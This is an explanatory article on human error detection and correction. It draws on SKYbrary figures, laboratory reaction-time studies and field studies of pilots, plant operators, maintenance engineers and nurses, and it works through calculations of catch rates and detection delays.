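An overall rate depends on how common each type of error is. SKYbrary puts the mix at 61 per cent skill-based, 27 per cent rule-based and 11 per cent knowledge-based errors. These add up to 99, so the weighted averages have to be divided by 0.99:

detected = (0.61 × 86 + 0.27 × 73 + 0.11 × 70) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 81 per cent

detected and corrected = (0.61 × 70 + 0.27 × 50 + 0.11 × 25) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 60 per cent

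| Level of performance | Share of errors | Detected (range) | Detected and corrected | Corrected once detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 61% | 86% (75–95%) | 70% | 81% |
| Rule-based | 27% | 73% (50–90%) | 50% | 68% |
| Knowledge-based | 11% | 70% (50–80%) | 25% | 36% |
| All errors | 99% | 81% (65–92%) | 60% | 74% |

Out of 100 errors, then, people would correct 60, notice another 21 without correcting them, and never notice 19. They would know about more than half of the errors they left uncorrected. An alert that made people notice every error would still leave many uncorrected unless it also helped them work out what to do.

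If people noticed each type of error at the lowest rate in SKYbrary's range, the same calculation gives 65 per cent of all errors noticed. At the highest rates, they would notice 92 per cent. The 81 per cent is therefore a rough central value. The 60 per cent has no such range, because SKYbrary gives only one figure for each correction share.

The mix of errors is also uncertain. MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, a set of course notes on software design, mentions statistics suggesting that about 60 per cent of errors are slips or lapses, but cautions that the share is "highly dependent on context". Suppose an administrator is setting up a system she has never used before, and 20 per cent of her errors are skill-based, 30 per cent rule-based and 50 per cent knowledge-based. With the same detection and correction rates for each type, she would detect 74 per cent of her errors, not much below the 81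 per cent for SKYbrary's mix. But she would detect and correct only about 42 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for SKYbrary's mix.

Skill-based errors are so common in SKYbrary's mix because people perform far more routine actions than any other kind, even though they are much less likely to go wrong on each one. According to the MIT notes, the chance of an error is typically 1 to 5 per cent per step of a learned procedure, and much higher per step of rule-based work or problem-solving. In 100 routine steps, a person would therefore make one to five errors on average. If she corrected 70 per cent of them, 0.3 to 1.5 would remain.

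Many of the errors that people fail to correct still happen in routine work. In SKYbrary's mix, 18 of the 40 uncorrected errors would be skill-based (slips and lapses), 14 rule-based and 8 knowledge-based. Knowledge-based errors would make up a fifth of the uncorrected errors, about twice their share of all errors, but skill-based errors would be the largest group because people make so many of them.

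The 60 per cent is not a catch rate, because SKYbrary's shares do not show whether people made their corrections before harm.

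## How quickly do people notice their errors?

Whether people correct an error before it causes harm depends partly on how soon they notice it. Measured delays range from a fraction of a second to nine days. Researchers can measure the shortest delays most precisely, because they can record muscle and brain activity while a volunteer presses buttons. For errors that people notice hours later, researchers often rely on people's memories.

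### Errors stopped before they are complete

The shortest times come from choice-reaction tasks, in which a volunteer sees a signal and presses one of two buttons as quickly as possible. In *Detecting and correcting partial errors* (Rochet, Spieser and colleagues, 2013), volunteers pressed with the left or right thumb depending on whether a light was red or green. The light could appear on the left or the right, and volunteers had to ignore its position. They pressed the wrong button in 7.8 per cent of trials when the light was on the opposite side from the correct thumb, and in 2.7 per cent when it was on the same side.

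Using electrodes over the thumb muscles, the researchers also found errors that did not lead to a button press. In 18.0 per cent of opposite-side trials and 7.5 per cent of same-side trials, the muscle of the wrong thumb contracted too weakly to press the button before the volunteer pressed correctly with the other thumb. Researchers call this a partial error. The correct muscle typically started to contract about 130 to 145 milliseconds after the wrong one.

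Blavier and colleagues report that people make ten times as many partial errors as full ones. In the experiment by Rochet and colleagues, the ratio was between two and three to one. Time pressure may explain much of the difference. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) reviews research in which people stopped 93 per cent of their wrong responses when they aimed for accuracy, but as few as 71 per cent when they aimed for speed. That is about 13 partial errors for every full error in careful work, and between two and three in hurried work. The review attributes much of the increase in errors under time pressure to people stopping fewer of the wrong movements they start.

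People can also make more errors without getting worse at stopping them. In one experiment that Vidal and colleagues describe, children made errors in 9.7 per cent of trials and young adults in 3.5 per cent. Both groups stopped about three quarters of their wrong responses, but the children started more of them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, by contrast, made more errors when they took dopamine medication, entirely because they stopped fewer wrong responses. A count of completed errors cannot distinguish between these two causes. If an administrator starts deleting the wrong directory more often, she may be typing more wrong names or correcting fewer of them before she presses Enter.

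People don't notice most of their partial errors. Rochet and colleagues asked volunteers after each trial how sure they were that they had made one. The volunteers noticed about a third of their partial errors and rarely reported one that had not happened. They were all psychology or neuroscience students who knew what to feel for, so people who are not looking for partial errors probably notice even fewer.

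The volunteers were also less likely to notice the partial errors they corrected fastest. The correct muscle started an average of 127 milliseconds after the wrong one when they missed the error, and 146 milliseconds after when they noticed it. Rochet and colleagues suggest that awareness takes time to build up, and that a very quick correction can interrupt it.

### The brain's error signal

Electrodes on the scalp pick up a wave of brain activity when someone presses the wrong button. According to Vidal and colleagues, the wave begins about 35 milliseconds after the wrong muscle starts to contract. The button goes down at least 70 milliseconds after the contraction starts, on average, so the brain responds to the error before the press is complete. *Error* (2013), a chapter from Sandia National Laboratories, puts the wave's peak at about 80 milliseconds after the response begins.

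The brain can produce this signal without feeling the finger move. Vidal and colleagues describe a patient who had lost the nerve fibres that carry such sensations. Her brain still produced a large signal when she made an error, and she could not have seen or heard anything early enough to explain it. They conclude that the brain can rely on its own prediction of what the movement will do.

The signal appears whether or not the person realises that she pressed the wrong button. *Error* explains that a second, later wave is generally absent when the person is unaware of the error. Partial errors, which people mostly fail to notice, produce the first wave but not the second. A weaker version of the first wave also follows correct responses, so it probably reflects a check that the brain makes on every response. A detection rate measured from the first wave would therefore include errors that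 the person never knew about.

The brain may still use this early detection to try to stop the movement. *Error cancellation*, a 2022 paper, proposes that detecting an error immediately cancels any movement still under way. Consistent with this, Vidal and colleagues report that the muscle activity behind a wrong press starts as strongly as for a correct one but begins to weaken after about 30 milliseconds. The attempt to stop comes too late to prevent the press, but it may explain why skilled typists hit wrong keys with less force.

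### Correcting an error in a fifth of a second

In the 1960s the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt asked volunteers in choice-reaction tasks to correct their errors as soon as they made them. The display did not show when they had pressed the wrong button. Rochet and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people can correct more than 95 per cent of such errors, although people report fewer corrections than they make.

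Rabbitt's volunteers corrected their errors faster than they could respond to any signal on the display, so they could not have been waiting to see the result of their action. In a later experiment that Vidal and colleagues cite, people took an average of 382 milliseconds to make a correct response, but only 179 milliseconds to correct a wrong one. Since a muscle needs about 70 milliseconds to press a button, the correction must have started about 110 milliseconds after the error.

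These conditions are about as favourable as they could be, because the volunteers still had the right answer in mind and had only one other button to press. Correcting a typing error takes more steps. As Pinet and Nozari point out, the typist has to stop, erase the wrong letter, insert the right one and carry on from the correct place. The 95 per cent figure also doesn't measure how often people catch mistakes, because a volunteer who had misunderstood the instructions would have no reason to press the other button.

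People also perform worse for a moment after an error. Vidal and colleagues explain that people respond more slowly to the next signal and, if it comes very soon, tend to make more errors too. The error probably draws their attention away from the task briefly. With more time before the next signal, they still respond more slowly but tend to be more accurate, which suggests that they have become more careful. If the same is true of commands, an administrator who notices that she has deleted the wrong directory should wait a moment before trying to repair the damage. The experiments can only suggest this, though, because pressing buttons is much simpler than repairing a server.

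Noticing an error almost immediately is no help if the person cannot act on it. Vidal and colleagues give the example of a railway accident at Flaujac in France on 3 August 1985. Two trains travelling in opposite directions on a single track had to pass each other at Assier station. One was late, but the traffic controller sent the other off on schedule. He realised his error almost at once but could not contact the driver, and 35 people died in the collision. A radio would have given him time to correct the error, even if he had noticed it no sooner. Similarly, an administrator at the software company GitLab stopped a deletion within seconds in 2017 but had already lost most of a database.

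### What the fingers notice and what the typist notices

In Logan and Crump's 2010 experiments, which hid some typing errors and inserted others, typists' reports matched what the screen showed, but their typing speed did not. According to Rieger and Bart, typists slowed down after real errors but not after inserted ones, and a later study by Snyder and others found the same. If the typists had slowed down because of what they saw, they would also have slowed down after the inserted errors.

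Logan and Crump explain this with two loops of control. An outer loop handles words and checks the screen for the right text. An inner loop handles keystrokes and checks the movements of the fingers. When a typist hits the wrong key and the screen shows the correct word anyway, the inner loop registers an error and typing slows, but the outer loop detects no error. When the screen shows an error the typist didn't make, the outer loop detects a wrong word even though the finger movements were correct.

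The typist slows down soon after the error, but this does not count as detection here because she has not connected any problem with her own action. An administrator can usually rely on the screen, since a command line normally shows exactly what she typed. But many command lines can also complete a name after its first few letters. If the computer fills in the wrong directory, the inner loop has no typing error to register, so she has to read the command to notice the problem.

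### Minutes spent handling errors in the office

*Error handling in office work with computers* (Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues, 1993) describes 1,155 errors that researchers recorded while observing 198 clerical employees at 11 companies and seven small firms in Germany. The employees spent about 10 per cent of their computer time handling errors. Although most of the work was routine, they needed support for more than 11 per cent of the errors, such as a colleague, an advisory service, on-line help or a manual.

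These six minutes measure error handling, which Blavier and colleagues define as the process from detecting an error to recovering from it. They don't include the delay before detection. A clerk who finds a wrong address three days after typing it and corrects it in ten seconds has a handling time of ten seconds and a detection delay of three days.

The 10 per cent figure also doesn't show how long each error took. A clerk who made three errors in an hour would have spent an average of two minutes on each, while one who made ten would have spent 36 seconds. Brodbeck and colleagues found that handling time also varied with the type of error, so even an accurate average could greatly understate the time spent on the errors that are hardest to repair.

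Handling time still matters for preventing harm, because a person who needs longer to repair an error has to start sooner. In *Some Surprising Differences Between Novice and Expert Errors in Computerized Office Work*, Prumper, Zapf and colleagues (1992) studied 174 clerical workers at 12 companies. Experts made as many errors as novices, apart from errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but spent less time handling them. An experienced clerical worker may therefore be able to notice an error later than a novice and still repair it in time.

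### Hours later in the aircraft hangar

People sometimes realise long after finishing a job that they did something wrong. Saward (2017) studied these moments among Royal Navy engineers in *Individual Latent Error Detection (I-LED) in UK Naval Aircraft Maintenance*. He was an air engineer officer and had seen people suddenly remember, without anyone checking their work, that they had left a tool in an engine bay or had not put back an oil filler cap.

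In his first study, published with Neville Stanton in 2015, Saward asked 48 engineers for one example each from the previous twelve months. Half were operatives, who did routine maintenance, and half were supervisors. After a briefing in groups of four, each engineer filled in a questionnaire about the task, the error and when they noticed it. Of the errors, 33 were lapses, 13 were mistakes and two were slips. Saward expected few slips because people usually notice a slip, such as dropping a tool, straight away.

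Forty-two engineers took an average of 201 minutes, or about three hours and twenty minutes, to notice their error. This leaves out five who did not say how long they had taken and one whom Saward excluded because he or she had taken nine days. Twenty-six of the 42 noticed within an hour and 30 within two hours, which Saward gives as 60 and 70 per cent. The other 12 must therefore have taken an average of at least 8.9 hours.

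These times are rough because the engineers were recalling delays from up to a year earlier, and many gave only a vague answer. If someone wrote "1 to 1.5 hours", Saward counted it as 75 minutes.

The engineers noticed their errors in several ways:

| How the engineer noticed | Number of engineers | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| The error came to mind | 11 | 61 minutes |
| A feeling of doubt or suspicion | 12 | 63 minutes |
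| Thinking back over the work | 10 | 195 minutes |
| Discussing the work | 3 | 310 minutes |
| A reminder related to the task | 12 | 343 minutes |

Thirty engineers noticed their error at work and 18 somewhere else, such as at home or in the car. One was returning tools when he saw the spanner he had used and realised that he had not tightened the bolts. Another noticed an error at home when a Sea King helicopter appeared on the television news.

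Saward expected reminders at work to make people notice their errors quickly, and was surprised that the group who had them took longest on average. But each group is so small that one or two very late discoveries could account for the difference. Of the 44 engineers who answered a question about false alarms, 33 had at some time suspected an error, checked, and found that they had not made one.

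Saward's first evidence for what he calls a "golden" two-hour window comes from the 30 engineers who noticed their error within that time. Because people forget details of past errors, he followed the questionnaires with a diary study of other naval engineers. He concludes that people are most likely to find an error if they deliberately review their work within two hours and in the same surroundings. He later tested prompts for such reviews.

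In the first study, 30 engineers noticed their error within two hours, and 26 of them did so within the first hour. Engineers who noticed an error while thinking back over their work took an average of 195 minutes, well outside the two-hour window. Two hours may be a sensible deadline for a review, but these figures would support one hour almost as well.

Like Sellen's diaries, the study includes only errors that people eventually noticed, so it cannot show what share of all their errors the engineers noticed within two hours. If for each of the 42 errors there was another that nobody ever remembered, the engineers would have noticed 30 out of 84 within two hours, or 36 per cent instead of about 70. But the study also left out errors that the engineers noticed while still doing the job, and including those would raise the share.

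### Why an average delay misleads

People notice many errors almost immediately, some hours later and others never. An average delay describes none of these groups well, and one very late discovery can change it a lot. Putting the nine-day report back into Saward's data would raise the average from 201 minutes to about 498, but would lower the share of engineers who noticed within two hours only from 71 to 70 per cent.

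A table of how many errors people have noticed by a given time is more useful. Suppose an administrator makes 100 errors, notices 60 within seconds, remembers 20 later and never notices the other 20. The table is based on these invented numbers and on the assumption that the 20 she remembers later follow the same pattern as the engineers' errors.

| Time since the error | Noticed by the engineers (measured) | Noticed by the administrator (invented example) |
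|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | Not included in the study | 60% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 70% | 74% |
| Eventually | 100% | 80% |

The engineers reach 100 per cent only because the study left out errors that nobody noticed.

If the administrator's 20 later discoveries take an average of 201 minutes, as the engineers' did, her average delay for all 80 errors she notices is about 50 minutes. If the server keeps deleted files for half an hour, she still notices at least 60 of the 80 errors in time to restore the files, even though her average delay is longer than that.

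The average also leaves out the 20 errors she never notices, since they have no delay to measure. It can therefore rise when she notices more errors. If a new monthly report led her to discover 10 of those 20 errors, each after five hours, she would notice 90 errors instead of 80, but her average delay would rise from 50 to 78 minutes. If she instead stopped remembering errors later, she would notice only 60, and her average delay would fall to a few seconds.

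The share of errors noticed by the deadline avoids both problems. It is the product of the first two factors in the catch rate formula. If she could still save the files by starting to restore them within an hour, the share in the table is 72 per cent. Keeping the files for a second hour would raise it to only 74 per cent. To find the catch rate, she would still have to multiply the share by the chance that the restoration works.

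## How often do pilots, plant operators and nurses catch their own errors?

Pilots, plant operators and nurses usually work near someone who can catch an error they have missed. Researchers have therefore mostly measured how often a crew catches errors, rather than how often individuals catch their own. In one study nurses noticed none of their medication errors, and airline crews respond to a little over half of theirs. Computer users in offices noticed 96.5 per cent of their errors, but much of the difference comes from which errors the researchers counted.

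### Errors on ordinary airline flights

In 1994, researchers at the University of Texas and Delta Airlines began developing a way to observe errors on scheduled flights from a spare cockpit seat. They guaranteed that neither the airline nor the regulator would use the observations against the crew, because pilots who feared consequences would have flown as they do for an examiner. For each error, the observer notes who made it, whether anyone detected it and what happened next. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) gives results from more than 4,500 such flights at 25 airlines. Crews averaged about three errors per flight, and observers saw none on a fifth of flights.

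Crews missed or did not respond to about 45 per cent of the errors, but only about 25 per cent of all the errors had a further effect on the flight. Six per cent led to another error, and 19 per cent put the aircraft in what Merritt and Klinect call an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude or an unstable approach to the runway.

Out of 100 errors, crews did nothing about 45, and 25 had a further effect. Even if all 25 were among the 45, at least 20 of the errors that crews did nothing about were harmless.

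The same figures imply that crews dealt successfully with between 30 and 55 per cent of all errors. They responded to 55 errors out of 100. If they had ignored all 25 errors that had a further effect, all 55 responses worked. If they had responded to all 25, only 30 responses worked. Even an undesired state need not lead to an accident, since a crew at the wrong altitude can normally climb or descend to the right one. If harm means an accident, far fewer than 25 per cent of the errors ended in harm.

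Unnoticed errors probably make up much of the 45 per cent, but not all of it. Some pilots notice an error and leave it alone because they think it doesn't matter or that a later check will deal with it. The archive also includes deliberate shortcuts, which pilots already know about. Thomas and Petrilli (2004), in *Error Management Training*, cite other observations of normal flights in which crews failed to detect up to half of their errors.

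Errors in handling the aircraft, such as selecting the wrong altitude or flying too fast, were much more likely to have a further effect than procedural errors, such as leaving out a callout. A wrong altitude setting moves the aircraft unless somebody changes it, while a missed callout usually changes nothing. About half of the errors were procedural and a third involved handling, but handling errors made up three quarters of those with a further effect, and procedural errors a little under a quarter. In a group of 100 errors, about 19 of the 33 handling errors and 6 of the 50 procedural ones would have a further effect.

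Errors made during descent, approach and landing were also more likely to have a further effect. Roughly one in three did, compared with one in five in the rest of the flight. These phases accounted for about 40 per cent of all errors but 55 per cent of those with a further effect.

### Two pilots and 899 deviations

Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, also observed from the jump seat but found that crews corrected far fewer errors. They watched 60 flights by three airlines from two countries and recorded 899 deviations in how crews flew, monitored and used checklists. Crews caught 18 per cent of them:

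| Kind of deviation | Number | Share the crew caught |
|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures, such as setting a switch wrongly | 314 | Just over 35% |
| Checklists, such as answering without looking | 194 | Just over 14% |
| Monitoring, such as leaving out a callout | 391 | About 6% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

The monitoring deviations lower the average because there were so many of them. Crews caught about 27 per cent of the other deviations. The monitoring deviations were 211 omitted callouts, 113 omitted verifications and 67 cases in which a pilot was not watching the aircraft. Most of them, like lapses, leave nothing for the other pilot to notice. They are also hard to correct. At all three airlines, the pilot who is not flying has to call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute reaches the assigned altitude 30 seconds later,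 and after that the callout has no purpose.

By contrast, crews caught most wrong entries on the autopilot control panel and just over half of the 62 times they set up a system wrongly. Both kinds of error leave a setting that either pilot can see and change.

A skipped check does harm only when there is another error it would have caught. Berman and Dismukes give the example of the crash of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in August 2005. Maintenance staff had left the cabin pressure selector on manual. The pilots missed this in their checks, did not recognise the warning horn and lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed. The autopilot kept the aircraft in the air until it ran out of fuel over Greece.

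Berman and Dismukes caution that some of the deviations were probably not errors. In 137 cases, a pilot made the 1,000-foot callout late or not at all, and some of these pilots may have sensibly put something more urgent first, such as a radio call. Even if crews caught none of these 137 deviations, leaving them out would raise the share caught only from 18 to 21 per cent, so they explain little of the low result.

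The other caveat, which matters more for detection, is that Berman and Dismukes could not tell from the jump seat whether a pilot had missed a colleague's deviation or had noticed it and kept quiet. The 18 per cent is the share of deviations that crews visibly dealt with, and they may have noticed considerably more.

In one case, the first officer swapped two digits when entering the heading that air traffic control had given the crew to fly after take-off. The captain was busy steering the aircraft onto the runway and did not check the entry. The observer had to step in because the error could have brought the aircraft into conflict with other traffic. Without an observer on board, the pilots would have taken off with the wrong heading entered.

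The crews in Berman and Dismukes's study caught a smaller percentage of their errors than the crews in the airline archive, but more errors per flight. Berman and Dismukes recorded 15 deviations per flight, and crews caught 18 per cent of them, or 2.7. The archive recorded three errors per flight, and crews responded to 55 per cent of them, or about 1.7. Berman and Dismukes's percentage is lower because they also counted many small deviations that crews rarely correct, so the gap probably doesn't reflect how careful the crews were.

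Neither rate measures how often pilots catch their own errors, but Berman and Dismukes report how often the monitoring pilot caught the flying pilot's deviations. Captains caught 27.9 per cent of first officers' deviations, and first officers caught 12.1 per cent of captains'. These average 20 per cent, slightly more than the overall rate of 18. The 20 and 18 per cent rates cover different sets of deviations, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that much of the 18 per cent is one pilot catching the other's deviations.

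### Who noticed the errors that pilots reported

Alexander does separate the pilot who made the error from everyone else. In 224 of the 245 incident reports she analysed, she could establish who had noticed the error. Air traffic controllers had noticed 118 of the errors (53 per cent), the pilot who made the error 54 (24 per cent), the other pilot 42 (19 per cent) and ground staff 10 (4 per cent). The 24 per cent may be slightly too high, because her breakdown by type of error contains only 45 cases of self-detection out of 218, or 21 per cent:

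| Type of error | Pilot who made it | Other pilot | Air traffic control | Ground staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips (43) | 14% | 26% | 60% | 0% |
| Lapses (85) | 26% | 16% | 52% | 6% |
| Mistakes (90) | 19% | 22% | 56% | 3% |

People noticed most of their slips in laboratory tasks, but in these reports pilots noticed their own slips in only 6 of 43 cases. The reports leave out most slips that pilots correct at once. One captain, for example, entered an altitude of 3,000 feet instead of 8,000, and would have had nothing to report if he had corrected it a second later.

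The 24 per cent is therefore a share of the reported errors that somebody noticed, and is a poor guide to how many of their own errors pilots notice. The reports leave out errors that pilots corrected early. They probably over-represent errors that a controller noticed, because a pilot who has been caught breaking a clearance has the most to gain from the scheme's protection against penalties. Both effects make the pilots' own share look too small. But the reports also leave out errors that nobody noticed, and including those would lower the share.

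Alexander describes an earlier study by Degani and others of 371 altitude deviations from the same reporting scheme. Controllers had detected 180 of them, just under half, which is close to her own result. One would expect this for altitude, since controllers know both the aircraft's assigned altitude and its actual one.

Controllers know much less about what happens inside the cockpit, which may explain why pilots in Alexander's data noticed 12 of their 24 knowledge-based errors themselves, but only 31 of 164 skill-based errors and 3 of 29 rule-based ones. In the laboratory, knowledge-based errors were if anything the hardest to notice. One captain reported breaking off a landing without knowing that the automatic control of engine thrust would disconnect in those conditions. The engines stayed at full thrust as he levelled off, and the aircraft flew too fast. A controller can't see how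 a pilot has set the thrust, so the crew has to notice some errors of this kind. With only 24 knowledge-based errors, though, the 50 per cent rate is rough.

Alexander also identified how the crew noticed the error in 120 cases where one of the two pilots caught it. Routine checks were the most common cue, at 31 per cent. A change in how the aircraft was flying accounted for 14 per cent, other unexpected outcomes for 22 per cent, checks prompted by suspicion for 15 per cent and alarms for 13 per cent. In the remaining 4 per cent, the aircraft's systems rejected the wrong action. Routine checks accounted for 17 of the 36 lapses for which she gives a cue.

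Routine checks accounted for a far larger share of detected errors than in Allwood's statistics experiment, probably because airline procedures specify what pilots check and when. The incident reports also inflate this share by leaving out most of the errors that pilots notice by sudden realisation.

Experienced pilots rely on more than checks to catch their errors. Thomas and Petrilli interviewed 14 senior training and checking pilots, who described keeping a mental picture of how the flight should be going and looking for any divergence from it. They also expected to make errors and treated a vague feeling of discomfort as a reason to look again. In Allwood's terms, they had learned to act early on error suspicion.

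### Wrong diagnoses in the control room

Nuclear plant operators can't see into the reactor, so in an emergency they have to work out what has gone wrong from their instruments. If they misdiagnose the problem, everything they do next can be a correct response to the wrong problem. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a 1987 review by Woods and others of several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies. When operators had misjudged the state of the plant, the correction came mainly from other crew members with a fresh point of view.

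Woods and colleagues call the failure to revise a wrong diagnosis "fixation". It usually begins with a reasonable judgement. Suppose an operator sees the water level in a tank fall and blames the gauge, because it has failed before. Then a second instrument shows falling pressure, and he puts that down to a pump he has just switched off. When an alarm sounds, he blames the faulty gauge again. He explains each sign of a leak separately, so he never considers them together. A colleague who walks in at this point sees all three signs at once and has not yet explained any of them away.

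Woods and colleagues describe three patterns of fixation. Some people try one explanation after another but never consider the right one. Others hold on to a single explanation and repeat the same action or recheck the same instrument, even though they can see that it isn't helping. A third group does not react at all, because they explain away each warning and believe that everything is normal.

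Taking every warning seriously doesn't solve the problem, because many alarms are false and an operator who changes his diagnosis with every new reading will never form a coherent picture of the plant. Researchers know how the emergency ended, so they can easily decide that a particular reading should have alerted the crew. Woods and colleagues warn about this bias, which can make operators look worse at noticing their errors than they were.

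Errors of diagnosis were common in a 1981 study, described by Alexander, in which 36 marine engineers dealt with faults in a simulator of a supertanker's engine control room. The engineers misidentified the fault in 26 per cent of their 86 errors, and in another 13 per cent they settled on a cause before looking at enough of the system. A further 27 per cent were steps they left out or did in the wrong order. They tended to go ahead once the evidence they had fitted their idea of the fault, without looking for evidence against it.

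That habit makes it hard for people to catch a wrong diagnosis alone, because they don't look for the evidence that would reveal it. An administrator who has decided that the network caused a web page to fail will keep testing the network. Someone who hasn't heard her theory may start by asking what she changed that morning.

Woods and colleagues call the time left before harm the "recovery interval", and say that one interval may follow another. If operators miss the chance to stop a leak, they may still have time to prevent damage to the reactor. So a colleague with a fresh view who arrives too late for the first deadline can still prevent the worst outcome.

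### Recoveries in a chemical plant

Chemical plant operators recover from some of their own errors without anyone recording it. In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, van der Schaaf and Kanse describe a Dutch plant with a very active reporting scheme. Staff filed about two reports a day, including many near misses, and nobody was punished for an incident they reported. Yet when the researchers read 50 of the reports, they found very few in which people described their own errors.

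They therefore asked the operators on one shift to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days and fill in a form whenever they realised they had recovered from one of their own errors. Twenty-one of the 24 operators took part. They recorded 33 recoveries and said they would have reported only three of these to the plant's scheme.

The operators wrote that they did not report these errors because there was nothing to learn from them, the reporting scheme was not meant for such things, they had put everything right themselves, or the errors had had no consequences. But they also judged that the errors could have had consequences as serious as those of the incidents people normally reported. No operator mentioned fear or shame, although many staff had expected it.

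At least 28 of the 33 recoveries left no consequences. Three left a minor delay, one a minor loss of production or quality, and one a minor repair bill. Recoveries in the 50 reports, which often involved several failures at once, were less often complete. Twenty left minor repair costs, and in 14 the hazard lasted for a significant time before someone corrected it. Van der Schaaf and Kanse suggest that people may find it easier to recover fully from their own errors than from technical faults or combinations of failures.

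As with other diaries, the 28 out of 33 is not a catch rate, and the operators probably left out many recoveries. The 21 operators worked 15 shifts each, or 315 in total, and recorded about one recovery every ten shifts. Volunteers who kept diaries of their everyday slips recorded more than six a week.

An incident database can badly understate how often people detect their own errors. Operators at the plant would have reported one in eleven of the errors they recovered from. If pilots also report one in eleven of the errors they notice themselves, but every error that someone else notices, the 54 self-detected errors in Alexander's sample would represent 594, compared with 170 that other people noticed. The pilots' own share would then be 78 per cent instead of 24. Nobody knows whether pilots report at the same rate as chemical workers, but the 24 per cent figure is compatible with pilots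 noticing most of the errors that anyone notices.

*Recovery uncovered*, a thesis based on five studies in the chemical industry, found that people who noticed an error did not always look for an explanation before taking countermeasures. When an error could soon cause harm, acting first gives them a better chance of correcting it in time.

### Medication errors

In a case described by Woods and colleagues, doctors prevented harm without ever detecting the error. During a heart bypass operation, the team was using a device to control the flow of a drug that lowers blood pressure. They had assembled it incorrectly, so the drug could flow freely, but a closed valve was holding it back. When the device sounded an alarm because nothing was flowing, a doctor opened the valve, and the drug poured into the patient. The device detected flow by counting drops, and a continuous stream has none, so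 it sounded the same alarm again.

The patient's blood pressure fell sharply. A doctor switched the device off, which cut its power but did not stop the flow. The team then ruled it out as a cause because it was off and had twice indicated that it was delivering nothing. While they looked for other explanations, they gave the patient drugs to raise the blood pressure, which happened to be the right treatment for an overdose. Someone later found the drug bag empty. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

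The doctors noticed a mismatch and dealt with its consequences, but they did not detect their error before the danger had passed. This case would count as a success in a study that measured harm but as a failure in one that measured detection.

In Barker's 1962 study, nine nurses noticed none of their 93 medication errors. If the errors were independent, zero out of 93 would still be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because the study covered only nine nurses in one hospital.

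Alexander's summary of the study gives several reasons why the nurses had so little chance of noticing their errors. In 37 per cent of the errors, the nurse had not given the dose at all, which left nothing to look at. In another 10 per cent, she had given it at least half an hour early or late. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* explains that omissions are the most common kind of error because a person can overlook a step while planning, forget it while waiting to do it, skip it while carrying out the task, or fail to see that it is missing when checking.

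The hospital's procedures hid other errors. Nurses gave drugs from a medication card and did not compare it again with the doctor's original order. If the card was wrong, even a careful nurse who checked the dose against it would find that it matched. Patients' reactions did not reveal these errors either, because staff attributed complications to the illness or to a poor response to the drug.

The study left out any error that a nurse corrected before it reached the patient. So it shows only that nurses were very unlikely to notice their own errors once those errors had reached the patient.

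More recent hospital research has paid more attention to the chances people have to catch an error. In *If only*, Kessels-Habraken and van der Schaaf examined 52 medication errors that ended in severe harm or death. They found 127 points at which someone could have caught the error, or about 2.4 per error, though some errors had none and one had 11. About three quarters of these opportunities were planned checks, and the rest arose by chance. Because the study included only errors that ended badly, it shows that several checks can all fail, but not how often they do.

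Few recent figures separate the errors people catch themselves from those their colleagues catch, and the clearest comes from prescribing. In one of the studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists had cancelled nearly half of the erroneous medication orders, so the doctors who wrote them can have cancelled at most a little over half. Like the 24 per cent for pilots, that is a share of the errors that somebody caught, so doctors must notice a smaller share of all their prescribing errors, unless none were missed.

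A pharmacist or nurse can still catch a doctor's prescribing error before it reaches the patient, but when a nurse gives the wrong dose, there is often nobody left to catch it. If doctors and nurses caught their own errors at the same rate, more patients would therefore be exposed to the nurses' errors.

### Why the rates differ so much

The studies differ in whose detection they measured and in which errors they could include:

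| Study | Who could catch the error | What the researchers counted | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapf and colleagues, office workers | The person who made it | Errors in everyday computer work | 96.5% noticed |
| Merritt and Klinect, airline archive | Either pilot | Errors seen from the jump seat, including deliberate shortcuts | About 55% detected and responded to |
| Alexander, incident reports | The pilot who made it | Reported errors that somebody had noticed | 24% noticed |
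| Berman and Dismukes, 60 flights | Either pilot | All deviations, including missed callouts | 18% corrected |
| Barker, nurses | The person who made it | Doses already given, missed or mistimed | 0% noticed |
| van der Schaaf and Kanse, chemical plant | Anyone | Operators' own errors from which they had recovered | 100% by design |
| Kessels-Habraken and van der Schaaf, hospitals | Anyone | Errors that had ended in severe harm or death | 0% by design |

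An invented example shows how much of this spread can come from counting alone. Suppose a pilot makes 100 errors. He corrects 60 within seconds and another 10 later. The other pilot catches 8, air traffic control catches 12, and nobody catches the last 10. Five researchers could study these same 100 errors and report very different results:

| Errors the researcher counts | Number | Caught by the pilot who made them | Caught by either pilot |
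|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 100 | 70% | 78% |
| Errors that last longer than a few seconds | 40 | 25% | 45% |
| Errors that last longer and that somebody then catches | 30 | 33% | 60% |
| Errors from which the pilot recovers | 70 | 100% | 100% |
| Errors that nobody catches | 10 | 0% | 0% |

The second row resembles a study that misses quick corrections, as Barker's did. The third resembles a collection of incident reports, the fourth a diary of recoveries and the fifth an investigation of serious harm. Leaving out the 60 quick corrections makes the largest difference, lowering the pilot's measured rate of catching his own errors from 70 to 25 per cent.

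Differences in counting are only part of the explanation, because errors are easier to notice in some jobs than in others. An office worker who types the wrong word can see it on the screen, whereas a nurse who forgets a dose sees nothing unusual. Office workers also have fewer demands on their attention than pilots during an approach. Berman and Dismukes describe a crew that had to descend unusually steeply to comply with an air traffic control instruction, and the monitoring pilot left out the callout at 1,000 feet above the airport. They observe that pilots tend to give up monitoring when they are busiest, which is when they most need it. Someone who made the same errors in the office and in the cockpit would probably notice fewer in the cockpit, even if researchers counted them the same way.

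A crew's catch rate also combines the chance that the person who made an error catches it with the chance that a colleague does if that person misses it.

crew's rate = own rate + (1 − own rate) × colleague's rate for the errors that are left

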